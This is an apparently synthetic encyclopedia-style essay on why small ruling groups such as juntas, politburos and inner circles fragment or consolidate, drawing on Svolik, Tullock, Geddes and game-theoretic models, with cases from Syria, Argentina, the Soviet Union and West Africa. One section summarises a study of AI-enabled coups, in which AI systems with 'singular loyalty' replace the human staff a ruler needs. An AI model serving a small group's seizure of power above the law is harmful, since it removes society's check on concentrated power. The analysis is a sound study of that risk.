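# Infighting and fragmentation within small groups that hold concentrated power

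## The argument that small ruling groups break apart

A ruling group is the few people who jointly hold decisive power over a state or an organisation, such as a politburo, a royal family, a military council or a dictator's inner circle. Many ruling groups have lost members to rivalry, arrest or murder within their own ranks. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders were behind the removal of more than two-thirds of the dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Such infighting bears on whether a handful of people who seized a great deal of power would keep it, or would soon fall out and lose it.

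Syria in the 1960s is a clear case of a ruling group breaking apart. After a coup in 1963 put the Baath Party in charge, real power lay with three of the officers behind the coup, Salah Jadid, Muhammad Umran and Hafez al-Assad, according to Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history*. A second coup in February 1966 removed Umran and made Jadid the de facto ruler. Jadid gave the defence ministry to Assad, whom New Lines Magazine's *Remembering My Brother and His Boss Salah Jadid* calls his "longtime comrade". By the autumn of 1968 the two men were openly at odds. They reached a compromise in March 1969, but it changed very little, according to Country Studies, and Assad overthrew Jadid in 1970.

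The three officers were a *junta*, which strictly means a ruling group of military officers and more loosely any small committee that took power by force. A *coup* is an illegal seizure of executive power by people inside the state, who may be the ruler's own colleagues and need not be soldiers. Svolik counts Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's replacement by Leonid Brezhnev in 1964 as a coup. A *purge* is the removal of members of the ruling elite by dismissal, imprisonment or killing, normally on the orders of someone who stays in power.

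A *lieutenant* is someone who could withhold cooperation that a ruler needs to command, coerce or administer. Assad was Jadid's lieutenant as well as his colleague, because Jadid needed somebody to run the armed forces. *Personal rule* is rule by one person whom no colleague can credibly threaten to remove, which is roughly the position Assad eventually held. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat. Timoneda and co-authors, who study what dictators do after failed coups, describe how a leader reaches this position by taking control of decisions and appointments at the expense of his top allies.

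The idea that small ruling groups cannot last is an old one. Aristotle thought oligarchy less safe than democracy because oligarchs can fall out with one another as well as with the people. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. No one rules alone. A ruler needs other people to command troops, run ministries and keep order.
2. The members of a ruling group are rivals. Each could gain if a colleague lost power, and each has some means of making that happen.
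3. No outside authority enforces their bargain. If the others cheat a member of his share, he has no court to go to.
4. So the group splits. Sooner or later one member moves against another, out of ambition or out of fear that the other will move first.
5. So its rule is short.

Most researchers accept the first premise. Boix and Svolik (2009) start from the observation that most dictators do not directly control enough resources to govern alone and therefore share power with notables. When Bashar al-Assad took over the Syrian presidency in 2000, he depended on a coalition that his father, Hafez, had built from old comrades-in-arms, business elites and Baath Party officials. Such allies are dangerous because a person who can run an army or a secret police force for a ruler can usually also turn it against him. According to Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*,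 threats of this sort, including palace coups, are why dictators often give political loyalists jobs that call for competence.

The rivalry in the second premise is mutual. Svolik argues that a dictator has the desire and the opportunity to gain power at his allies' expense, and that only their threat to replace him effectively deters him. So the allies must maintain that threat, and the dictator always has a reason to remove anyone who could carry it out. Hafez al-Assad spent his last years eliminating people who might have challenged his son's succession, whether or not they planned to.

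On the third premise, Boix and Svolik explain that an authority strong enough to hold a dictator to his promises would also limit his power, making him less than a dictator. This creates what economists call a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one party will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Svolik adds that violence is always available as a last resort for settling disputes, which makes trusting the wrong person more dangerous.

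These premises are good reasons to expect trouble, but they do not quite establish that the group splits. Members who lack an outside enforcer may still deter one another, and a ruler who expects his allies to revolt if he grabs too much may decide to grab less. Councils and politburos can help. According to Svolik, regular meetings under known rules let members notice early when the ruler is taking more than his share, and also spare them fights that start from a false suspicion. So the fourth step is a claim about how likely a split is, which depends on the group.

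### Three outcomes that the argument merges

The fifth step has a bigger problem, because "the group splits" can describe at least three different events.

One way a small ruling group can break apart is *narrowing*, in which some members lose their places while the rest keep power. Syria's junta narrowed twice, from three men to two and then to one.

Another is the replacement of a leader inside a surviving regime. Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in the hope of ending the secular regime that he led. Hosni Mubarak, a military officer and party official from Sadat's inner circle, quickly took his place, and the same group went on governing by the same basic rules. (Here the blow came from outside, but colleagues can bring about the same result, as Khrushchev's did.)

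The last is *regime collapse*, in which the whole ruling group loses power. In Iran in 1979, a new group ended the monarchy, arrested most of the Shah's powerful supporters who were still in the country, and filled the decision-making posts with its own clergy and commanders.

Only regime collapse returns power to people outside the group. The falls of Umran and Jadid changed which officer gave the orders in Syria but gave the public no more say. After seven years of infighting among the officers, Assad ruled for thirty years and his son succeeded him. The family held power for more than fifty years in all, until December 2024. Frequent quarrels, arrests and palace coups are therefore not enough to show that concentrated power is short-lived, since they may show only that belonging to the group is dangerous.

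Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They defined a regime by the basic formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leader and policy. On this definition, the Somoza family's whole period in power in Nicaragua is one regime, whoever held the top office. But a coup that replaces a military council dominated by one ethnic group with a council dominated by another is a change of regime because different interests now control the state, even though officers rule before and after it.

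They found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies led to a change of regime. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes ended in democracy. They also found that researchers who use changes of leader as a stand-in for changes of regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50%.

The 45% figure is still high enough to support the claim that a ruling group is in real danger when it loses its leader. But it covers every kind of leadership change, including popular uprisings, lost elections and natural deaths, so it doesn't measure how often infighting brings a regime down. Defending the fifth step would require showing that narrowing, or a fight over the top job, makes a later collapse more likely. This is plausible, because a purge can deprive a regime of its best officers, and a divided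 group may be slow to respond when a crowd or a foreign army arrives.

If Svolik is right, infighting that ends in one person's rule can instead leave power more secure than it was at the start, at least while the winner lives. He argues that established autocrats have long tenures precisely because they have eliminated the threats from their own coalition, and that when their rule does end, the cause is usually something else. A foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and a stroke ended Stalin's rule.

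### Tullock's claim that juntas shrink to one man

Gordon Tullock, an American economist who helped to found public choice theory (the use of economics to study political behaviour), argued in his 1987 book *Autocracy* that juntas are unstable. Power sometimes passes to such a council, typically after a coup, but he held that it almost always collapses into the rule of a single autocrat.

His reason, as Dominic Ricottone's wiki notes on *Autocracy* summarise it, is that the coalition in power shares the benefits of office only among its members, so a rival coalition can form by promising the same benefits to fewer people. The rival coalition removes the senior leadership, and everyone below moves up a rank. Suppose five members of a junta share the spoils equally. Any three of them could expel the other two and raise their shares from a fifth to a third each. Two of those three could then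 expel the last and take half each, and whichever of them ousted the other would take everything.

Expectations speed the process up. Once members can see which side will win, they hurry to join it, because nobody gains by staying in a coalition that is about to lose. This is why Tullock thought a dictator's reputation for survival was so important. Econlib's profile *Gordon Tullock* reports his view that a dictator needs his countrymen to believe that anyone who tries to overthrow him will fail, whether or not they think him good or just.

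Tullock's examples were the collective leaderships that followed Lenin's death, Stalin's death and Khrushchev's overthrow in the Soviet Union, along with many South American juntas. The Soviet cases do not fit the fifth step well, because the Communist Party kept power through all three episodes and held it until 1991. Tullock did not draw the fifth step's conclusion himself. He wrote, in a passage that the Future of Freedom Foundation reproduces, that the overthrow of a dictator "simply means that there will be another dictator". He also thought that a ruler could plan his succession by leaving power to a council and letting one man emerge from it, and he considered this method rare but fairly successful. His claim, if true, supports the fourth step of the argument and counts somewhat against the fifth.

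The argument may also be too strong. Svolik expects the rise from first among equals to unchallengeable autocrat to be systematic but rare, because a ruler must get away with several power grabs before his allies can no longer stop him. Game theorists have since replied to Tullock that members who can foresee their own elimination may refuse to start eliminating others. In the example above, the weakest of the three plotters has good reason to worry about what will happen to him once the first two victims are gone.

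### Why AI reopens the question

The later steps of the argument all depend on the first premise. Rulers face betrayal because they need people who are able to betray them. Syria's rulers, for example, needed a defence minister, who then seized power from them.

That dependence might not be permanent. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, starts from the same observation that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that this reliance spreads power through society. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and public administration, and can control robots able to do a soldier's work. Rulers could replace their staff with such systems and give them what Forethought calls *singular loyalty*, meaning open obedience to one person or small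 group above the law or the institution the systems serve. A coup leader who came to power with human help could later replace those helpers too, including his closest allies.

If that happened, the first premise would be false, or at least much weaker than it has ever been, and centuries of experience with juntas and politburos would be a doubtful guide. One view is that AI would stabilise a ruling group because its members would no longer depend on lieutenants who could turn on them. The opposing view is that the members would still fight, but over who controls the AI.

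## How long juntas last and who removes rulers

Svolik found that insiders brought down most of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally. He studied 316 leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it other than through natural death, an election, a vote of a ruling body or hereditary succession. He focused on these exits because they were the most likely to be against the leader's will. He could establish how 303 of the 316 leaders fell, and his percentages are shares of those 303.

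| How the dictator lost office | Number | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The 68% is a share of only those dictators who left unconstitutionally. In *Dictators Who Dominate*, McGovern (2016) used the same data and found that roughly two-thirds of all dictators in the period left this way. Insiders therefore removed about 45% of all dictators (68% of two-thirds).

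The 205 removals include more than quarrels inside a ruling group, because Svolik counts anyone in the government or the repressive apparatus as an insider. A garrison commander who had never sat on a ruling council would count. In some cases, pressure also came from outside the ruling group. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright 2014) describes African coups in which a civilian dictator ordered the army to put down demonstrations and the officers overthrew him rather than fire on fellow citizens.

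*How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, reserves the word "coup" for overthrows by the regime's own soldiers, which would leave out Khrushchev's fall. Totals vary widely because definitions differ. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on irregular changes of leader, cites one data set in which coups make up more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, and another with 245 coup removals between 1950 and 2024. In Svolik's data, coups remain the most common unconstitutional exit even when he excludes rulers who lasted less than a year, so his ranking does not depend on new rulers being easy targets.

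These figures count only rulers who fell. They leave out plots that failed or that the ruler discovered in time, as well as arrests of deputies and defence ministers. Infighting must therefore be more common than the figures suggest, and rulers must win more often. The missing cases make the fourth step of the argument (the group splits) look stronger and the fifth (its rule is short) look weaker. A quiet regime is also hard to interpret, because its members may be content or too frightened to plot.

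### The ruler's tenure and the regime's life

McGovern calculated from Svolik's data that the median dictator served three and a half years. The mean was higher, at 7.2 years, because a few reigns were very long. Only about one in ten dictators lasted 20 years or more. Excluding those who fell within their first year raises the median to six years.

On average, leaders are ousted after about seven years, half the average life of a regime, according to *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, in which Geddes, Wright and Frantz introduced their data set of 280 regimes. They sorted regimes by who controls policy, appointments and the security forces. In a *military regime*, a group of officers controls them and can restrain the officer who leads. In a *dominant-party* regime (*single-party* in earlier work), the ruling party controls them. In a *personalist* regime, one man controls them,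 whether or not he is a military officer.

The gap between leader and regime differs by type. Military regimes lost their leaders at a rate of 16% to 20% a year, depending on the source of the leadership data, but the regimes themselves failed at about 13% a year. If those rates held steady, a military regime would have about a one-in-four chance of lasting ten years, and its leader would have a chance of between 11% and 17%. Monarchies lost leaders at about 5% a year and failed at about 2%, which would give a royal family roughly an 80% chance of lasting the decade. In personalist regimes the two rates are close together, since the regime is largely the ruler. (The leadership rates leave out natural deaths and foreign invasions.)

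This classification grew out of one that Barbara Geddes made in 1999, as Geddes and colleagues explain. The older version covers regimes from 1946 to 1998 and ranks the types in the same order:

| Regime type | Average life of regimes that had ended | Share still in power in 1998 | Average share that ended in any five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 8.8 years | 11% | 35% |
| Personalist | 15.1 years | 16% | 20% |
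| Single-party | 22.7 years | 50% | 8% |

Juntas are the most fragile of the three regime types. In *The Politics of Dictatorship*, Frantz and Ezrow (2011) argue that junta leaders fall so often because officers who want to remove their leader already command troops and belong to an organisation through which they can coordinate. Party bosses have the organisation but usually not the troops. The followers of a personalist ruler tend to have neither, and they compete with one another for his favour.

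The average of 22.7 years understates how long single-party regimes last, because half of them were still in power in 1998, at an average age of about 35 years. The average for military regimes overstates how long they last, because the 1999 classification left out autocracies that lasted less than three years, and most of those were military. An older count that includes them puts the average life of a military regime at about five years.

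The 1999 classification generally went by a regime's later and more stable phase, so a junta in which one officer defeated his colleagues would count as personalist from the start. Idi Amin, who seized power in Uganda in 1971 and had many of his fellow officers murdered, is in the personalist group for this reason. Men with a military background led a little over half of all personalist regimes. The 8.8-year average therefore describes juntas whose members kept restraining one another, while those that narrowed to one man count toward the personalist average, which is more than 50 percent longer. The longer average is the opposite of what one would expect if narrowing were usually the first stage of collapse. It does not prove that narrowing prolongs a regime, because an officer able to dominate his colleagues may have had an easier country to govern to begin with.

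Officers also last longer in power with civilian help. *Military Rule* reports that about 60% of dictators who seized power by force later created a party or allied themselves with an existing one, and that regimes whose military leaders later created a party survived three times as long on average as those without one. Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of *How Dictatorships Work*, reports a similar advantage, a factor of two, for party rule in general. Some of the difference is probably selection, since a ruler who is already fairly secure has more time to build a party.

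How long military regimes last also varies by period. In the early 1960s, only one of the eight existing military regimes ended within five years, whereas six of eleven did in the early 1980s, during a severe economic crisis. Successful coups became much rarer after the Cold War, until a new series began in Africa in 2020. An average for the whole period since 1946 combines these different conditions, and each five-year figure is based on a small number of regimes.

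Insiders sometimes bring down the whole regime. Coups triggered 102 of the 201 autocratic breakdowns between 1950 and 2004. But in many of these cases a different group took over, as when Thomas Sankara's military government replaced Saye Zerbo's in Burkina Faso in the 1980s. Geddes and colleagues count that as a change of regime because Sankara's faction was rooted in different ethnic groups. Most coups within military governments replace one general with another and leave the regime in place.

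### Argentina, 1976 to 1983

Argentina's last military government went through leaders quickly and still lasted for more than seven years. The heads of the army, navy and air force, Jorge Videla, Emilio Massera and Orlando Agosti, seized power in March 1976 with broad support among senior officers. The factions had spent months negotiating how to share power. They placed a junta of the three commanders above the president, divided ministries and provincial governorships among the services, and agreed that the presidency would rotate. This arrangement was so cumbersome that at times the government could hardly make decisions.

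Videla, the first president, tried to go back on the agreement to rotate the office. He failed because senior officers never completely lost the power to choose the president, and in March 1981 he handed over to another general, Roberto Viola. The junta removed Viola that December because, according to Frantz and Ezrow, its members were upset that he had opened a dialogue with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet. Leopoldo Galtieri, the army's commander and a junta member, replaced him.

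In April 1982 Galtieri's government invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims. Britain recaptured them in June, and Galtieri's fellow generals forced him out within days. The army then chose a retired general, Reynaldo Bignone, as president without the agreement of the navy and the air force, and both services left the junta in protest until September. Bignone's government held elections in October 1983, and Raúl Alfonsín, a civilian, became president that December.

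Four generals held Argentina's presidency for an average of less than two years each, and colleagues forced out two of them. Counting each leader as a separate regime would make this period look like several short dictatorships in a row. In the regime data it is a single regime with a fairly typical lifespan for its type.

Argentina's junta is also a poor example of one that infighting destroyed. The regime survived Viola's removal, and the services did not split openly until after the defeat. Infighting may still have contributed indirectly. Some political scientists argue that military governments with an uncertain hold on power start wars to rally support at home. If that was part of Galtieri's motive, the junta's internal weakness helped cause the war that directly brought down the regime.

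### Leaving power by choice

Bignone's officers organised an election and went back to barracks, as many juntas do. Geddes and colleagues report in *Military Rule* that force ended about 43% of the military regimes that broke down between 1946 and 2010, compared with 64% of dominant-party regimes and more than 90% of personalist ones. They count insurgency, popular uprising and invasion as force in the text, and add coups in the chart. Nearly all the peaceful endings led to democracy. Outgoing military rulers took part in only 19% of the elections that marked such transitions, whereas dominant-party incumbents ran in 83% and personalist incumbents in 78%.

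A short regime is therefore weak evidence that the group fell apart, since its members may have left because they thought their work was done. But the two are hard to tell apart in practice, because disagreement among officers is one of the main reasons they leave. Most professional soldiers care more about the unity of the armed forces than about holding office, and the worst outcome for them is a civil war between parts of the army.

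Geddes has compared the position of officers in a junta to a game that economists call the *battle of the sexes*. One member of a couple wants to see a film and the other an opera, but both would rather go to either together than go out alone. Similarly, one faction of officers may want to govern and another to withdraw, but both would accept their second choice to avoid dividing the army. When a quarrel becomes dangerous, they can often agree to withdraw, so infighting can end a junta's rule without any member defeating the others.

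Officers can give up power more easily because most of them keep their careers, and nervous civilian governments often raise their pay. Party officials and a dictator's cronies seldom have such comfortable alternatives. They compete for position just as officers do, but they have more reason to avoid bringing down the regime, which may largely explain why their regimes last longer. The nine-year average for juntas is therefore a doubtful guide to how long a small group will last if its members have no military careers to return to.

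### West African juntas since 2020

Officers seized power in Mali in August 2020, in Guinea in September 2021, in Burkina Faso in January 2022 and in Niger in July 2023. At the end of 2025 men from those juntas still ruled all four countries, although several of their colleagues had lost power.

Burkina Faso had the clearest case of a counter-coup. Lieutenant-Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba led the takeover, and eight months later Captain Ibrahim Traoré, a junior member of the same movement, overthrew him. Traoré kept the movement's name, and his government has since said it foiled several plots against him. By the rule that separates Sankara's coup from a change of general, Traoré's coup looks more like a change of leader than a change of regime.

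Five colonels led the coup in Mali. They installed a retired officer, Bah Ndaw, as interim president, with one of the five, Assimi Goïta, as his deputy. In May 2021 Ndaw dropped two of the colonels from the cabinet, and Goïta had him arrested and took his place. All five still held senior posts at the end of 2025, a long time for a junta to stay intact. They did face trouble from lower in the military, and in August 2025 the government arrested dozens of soldiers, including two generals, over an alleged plot.

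Guinea's junta narrowed while its leader, Mamady Doumbouya, stayed in power. General Sadiba Koulibaly, once the junta's second-ranking member, died in custody in June 2024, shortly after a military court convicted him of desertion. A count of fallen rulers would not include him because he was not the junta's leader. Doumbouya won a presidential election in December 2025. In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tiani, who had commanded the elected president's guard, was sworn in for a five-year term in March 2025.

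By then, the four regimes had existed for a combined 16 years or so. At the historical failure rate of 13% a year, one would have expected about two of them to collapse, and there was about an 11% chance that none would. They have done somewhat better than earlier juntas, but that could be luck, and at the end of 2025 the oldest was less than six years old.

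## Why power-sharing promises fail inside a ruling group

Videla honoured the agreement to rotate Argentina's presidency only because senior officers could still choose the president. Such deals tend to fail when a ruler's colleagues lose the power to replace him, and the deal itself can cause them to lose it. Members of a ruling group divide ministries, commands and revenue among themselves, and many of these make their holders stronger. The member who gets the interior ministry also gets the police files, and one who controls appointments can fill the next rank down with people who owe him their jobs. After a few years, such a member may be able to take more than his agreed share because his colleagues' threat to remove him has become less convincing. His colleagues can foresee this, so they have reason to distrust the deal when they make it.

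In *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Magaloni (2008) models the problem as a game with three moves. A potential rival first decides whether to build a conspiracy, for example by cultivating army officers, or to work within the regime. The dictator then decides whether to give him a share of the spoils. Finally, the rival decides whether to rebel.

An ally who has built no means of overthrowing the dictator poses no threat, so the dictator can keep the spoils at no risk. A loyal ally therefore gets nothing, whatever the dictator promised him. An ally who expects this is better off conspiring if he would be reasonably good at it.

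Buying off a strong rival does not work either. Suppose the top office is worth 100, a rebellion has an even chance of success and costs the rebel 20, and the rival's own organisation already brings him 20. Rebelling is worth 30 to him on average (half of 100, minus 20), and staying quiet is worth 20. If the dictator pays him 15, the figures become 45 and 35, because he keeps the money either way. Rebelling is still worth 10 more, so the dictator gains nothing by paying. Paying in instalments would give the rival a reason to stay loyal, but only if he trusted the dictator to keep paying.

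### How a dictator outgrows his allies

*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) and Svolik's 2012 book describe how the balance of power between a dictator and his allies shifts over time. The dictator starts as the first among equals. He can try to take a little more power than they agreed, perhaps by giving a key command to a loyalist or making a decision without consulting anyone. His allies see only hints of this, and most of the hints could have an innocent explanation.

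Allies who suspect the dictator of breaking a promise must decide whether to rebel. Rebellion is dangerous. A failed plotter may lose his life, and about a third of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 involved overt violence. So the allies will let some suspicious acts pass, and a dictator who knows this has room to cheat. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, attribute this opportunity to the combination of hidden actions and promises that nobody can enforce. They add that even slight doubt about whether a rebellion would succeed weakens the allies' threat.

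Each grab that succeeds makes the next one safer. A related model in Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, shows why. Suppose a coalition needs 60% of all the power in a country to govern. A ruler who holds 20% himself needs allies with another 40%, which leaves 40% outside the coalition. A challenger who unites all the outsiders is then 20 points short, so he must win over half of the ruler's allies. As the ruler's own share grows, he needs fewer allies, and the challenger must win over a larger fraction of them:

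| Ruler's share of power | Allies' share | Fraction of allies who must defect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | One half |
| 30% | 30% | Two-thirds |
| 35% | 25% | Four-fifths |

At 40%, every ally would have to defect. Allies also become harder to recruit for a plot. In the model, an ally joins only if the challenger's offer exceeds the fraction of allies who must defect multiplied by the sum of his pay from the ruler and the punishment for failure. If the pay and the punishment are each worth 10, the offer must exceed 10 when half the allies have to defect and 16 when four-fifths do. The formula also implies that a ruler can substitute harsher punishment for better pay.

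Svolik concludes that relations between a dictator and his allies settle into one of two forms. In a *contested autocracy*, the allies can restrain the dictator, though imperfectly, by threatening to rebel. In an *established autocracy*, or personal rule, they no longer can. Svolik finds the same distinction in Machiavelli, who wrote that the King of France could not take away his barons' privileges without endangering himself, whereas the Turkish sultan's ministers were his slaves.

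Established autocrats are rare but keep appearing, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a dictator must get away with four power grabs to become one, and his chances of success are 50% on the first, 60% on the second, 70% on the third and 80% on the fourth. His chance of getting through all four is about 17%. Among a hundred dictators who tried, we would expect about 17 to succeed and the rest to fail or stop early.

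A failed rebellion can also speed up a dictator's accumulation of power. Timoneda and co-authors find that large and quite rapid increases in personal power follow failed coup attempts. They argue that a failed coup reveals information and gives the dictator a strong motive and a good opportunity to take power from the rest of the coalition. A half-hearted plot is therefore worse for the allies than no plot, which gives them another reason to wait.

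*Trajectories of Consolidation*, a Duke University dissertation, objects to explanations of this general kind, in which a dictator rises because his colleagues fail to stop him. It argues that such explanations make his success look like a result of luck and his colleagues' negligence, when he had to work out how to take power from strong opponents. Svolik's dictator does act strategically, but the model barely covers tactics such as whom to attack first, which mattered a great deal in Stalin's case.

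### Stalin's rise, 1922 to 1929

Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in April 1922. The post gave him great influence over who held party jobs in the provinces, and so over who attended party congresses, though it looked administrative and he was less famous than several of his colleagues. That winter Lenin, who was seriously ill, dictated notes warning that Stalin had gathered enormous power and recommending that the party move him to another post.

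The party's leaders considered the notes in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death. Removing Stalin would probably never be as easy again. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who led the party with him, argued for keeping him because they were more worried about Leon Trotsky, the head of the Red Army. Trotsky lost that position in January 1925. Later that year Zinoviev and Kamenev turned against Stalin, who defeated them at the December congress with the help of Nikolai Bukharin and his allies. Zinoviev and Kamenev then joined forces with Trotsky, but it was too late, and the party expelled all three at the end of 1927. Stalin broke with Bukharin in 1928 over the forced collection of grain, and Bukharin lost his seat on the Politburo, the party's top committee, in November 1929.

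Each time, some of the people who could have stopped Stalin thought another colleague was more dangerous. Each of his victories also removed people who might have joined the next attempt to restrain him. This fits the model's prediction that a dictator's chances improve over time. The secrecy in the model fits less well, because much of the struggle took place in open debates and votes. Stalin's colleagues could see what he was doing, but they misjudged how strong it would make him.

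Stalin was not immune by 1929 either. Boix and Svolik date his immunity to the purges of 1936 to 1938, and say the Politburo generally followed its formal rules on membership, agendas and decisions until then. Afterwards the rules stayed essentially the same on paper, but Stalin made the important decisions with four to eight colleagues he chose. They often met late at night and kept no records.

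### What councils and parties can do

A council cannot enforce a deal by itself, but it can help members find out whether someone has broken it. In Boix and Svolik's model, the ruler knows how much revenue the government has, but his allies do not. When he pays them less than he promised, he may be keeping the money, or there may be a real crisis. The allies cannot tell which, so they have to consider rebelling each time he underpays them, because otherwise he could cheat freely.

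Allies can therefore overthrow an honest ruler by mistake. If real crises come one year in five, and a rebellion in such a year would succeed 30% of the time, he has a 6% chance of losing power each year and about a 46% chance over ten years. Regular reviews of spending, or a council that has to approve major policies, would remove this risk by showing the allies that the crisis is real. They would also make the ruler more willing to keep the deal, since he could expect to enjoy his own share for longer.

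Councils also help members spot a power grab. In 1957, several Soviet leaders came to suspect that Khrushchev's attacks on Stalin's legacy and his habit of acting alone were preparations for getting rid of them. They tried to remove him and failed. Boix and Svolik treat the episode as evidence that collective leadership gave members enough information to notice a threat. It is hard to know whether the plotters had judged Khrushchev's intentions correctly, because he drove them out afterwards for having plotted.

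Magaloni's remedy is a party that controls careers. If the party assigns offices and an ally expects it to last, he can look forward to a series of better jobs in return for loyalty. He may prefer this to a risky conspiracy, even if he gets nothing now. The dictator gives up some control over appointments and is safer in exchange. But the party must be able to keep its promises without the dictator's permission. Stalin's party controlled careers thoroughly, yet it gave his colleagues little protection because he controlled the party.

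Boix and Svolik find a similar limit. Even when a council exposes a violation, its members must be able to punish it, so rules stop working once the ruler is much stronger than everyone else. Stalin's last years provide a small test of this, because his health was failing and he was often away from Moscow. Between 1950 and 1952, his colleagues met without him about 40 times a year, under clear rules and with a proper committee structure. They had no working institutions when Stalin was present but created them when he was absent, which suggests that the imbalance of power had been the obstacle.

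The statistical evidence is weaker than the historical evidence. Boix and Svolik used legislatures as a stand-in for power-sharing institutions and found that dictators with a legislature lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for those without. After they controlled for factors such as national income, dictators with a legislature had roughly one-eighth the risk of a coup. But cause and effect could run the other way, because a dictator who feels safe may be more willing to let a legislature meet.

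They also tested whether dictators who need allies less are less likely to create a legislature. A government can fairly easily control an economy that depends on a single export, and use the income to pay subordinates instead of sharing power. In such economies, a dictator without a legislature had about a 1 in 28 chance of creating one in a given year, compared with 1 in 8 in a highly diversified economy. However, they found no significant effect for oil exports, where one would expect the effect to be clearest.

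Later researchers have been more sceptical. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) reports limited empirical support for the idea that legislatures make a leader's promises credible, partly because nobody can measure the mechanism directly. The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow* argues that the effect of such institutions on coups depends on who is plotting and what they want. This seems right, because a council may reassure a minister worried about his share but has little to offer an officer who wants to replace the whole ruling group.

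### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem that political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. It makes the commitment problem worse, because the ally with the most military power is the one a ruler needs most and can least hold to a bargain. Some rulers have dealt with it by keeping the army weak, as Zine El Abidine Ben Ali did in Tunisia. The Baathists who took power in Iraq in 1968 got rid of their military accomplices immediately afterwards.

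McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that a dangerous enemy can make a general less likely to rebel, because if he seized power he would have to face the enemy himself. They reject the usual account, in which a ruler who faces such an enemy has to build a strong army and so runs a greater risk of a coup. Suppose the general values supreme power at 100 and his present position at 40, and that a coup would succeed three times out of four but lose him 10 either way. With no enemy, a coup is worth 65 to him (75 minus 10), so he rebels. If an enemy will destroy whoever is in charge three times out of four, loyalty is worth 10 (a quarter of 40) and a coup 8.75 (a quarter of 75, minus 10), so he stays loyal.

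In their model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always keep the general loyal. He picks an officer from a group that already does well under the regime and, if necessary, gives him fewer troops than the war requires. Coups happen when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a serious war may build a large army and then find that the threat was small, which leaves a powerful general with little to fear. A ruler who expects a minor threat keeps the army small and loyal, and may lose the war.

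McMahon and Slantchev also doubt that rulers should choose incompetent officers for their loyalty, as Egorov and Sonin have suggested some do. An able general with a small budget is no more dangerous than an incompetent one with a large budget, and he costs less.

Their argument assumes that the general loses everything if the enemy wins. Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that a competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it can betray a ruler without staging a coup, by declining to defend him. Romania's army did this in December 1989, when it stopped using force against the crowds and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. Paine concludes that an outside threat makes a competent army loyal only if the challengers are radical enough to endanger everyone in the regime's elite. This condition is much narrower than the presence of a strong enemy, and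 I think it is more realistic.

### When each ally waits for another to act

Svolik's model treats the allies largely as a unit, but each member of a real coalition would prefer to leave the risk of restraining the dictator to someone else, which economists call *free-riding*. Anyone who restrains the dictator makes all the allies safer but may end up in prison.

In the volunteer's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, adding members can make it more likely that nobody acts. Suppose any one member could stop a power grab alone, but would lose half of what he gained by doing so. If the members cannot coordinate and all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody acts is 25% in a group of two and 46% in a group of ten. A larger coalition can therefore have more total power and still be less likely to resist. Boix and Svolik's formula doesn't capture this because it includes how much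 power the allies hold but not how many people hold it.

A 2026 analysis of 2,515 years of autocratic rule since 1946 supports the idea. It measures resistance by insiders' attempts to replace the leader while keeping the regime. The army made fewer such attempts when the ruling party was stronger, and the party made fewer when the army was stronger. In the model's predictions, the chance of an army coup falls almost to zero when a weak party becomes a strong one.

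An army might not rebel because it is content. The statistical model is meant to account for this by separating regimes in which nobody wanted to rebel from those in which people wanted to but did not act. However, this difference cannot be observed directly, and a strong party may control officers in ways unrelated to free-riding.

Mistrust could also cause power-sharing promises to fail. When a regime has two powerful groups, each has to worry that the other will side with the dictator. Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that allies who lack cohesion lose their influence over a dictator even when he shares a lot of power.

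Another result in the 2026 analysis supports the free-riding explanation. Armies that rely on armoured vehicles find it harder to stage a coup, because these forces are slow and poorly suited to fighting in cities. If party officials had been leaving coups to the army, they should act more often when the army is less able to stage one. They did, but the effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in mechanisation was associated with a 12% rise in the likelihood of a party-led coup. The mistrust explanation does not obviously predict this, since tanks that are awkward to use in a coup can still defend a dictator against one.

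## When members of a junta eliminate one another and when they stop

A member of a ruling group who helps expel a colleague is then in a smaller group, where he may be expelled next. If he foresees this, he has a selfish reason to protect a rival. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built a model on this idea in papers from 2008 and 2009. They showed that a junta need not shrink to one man, but it can if its members are impatient.

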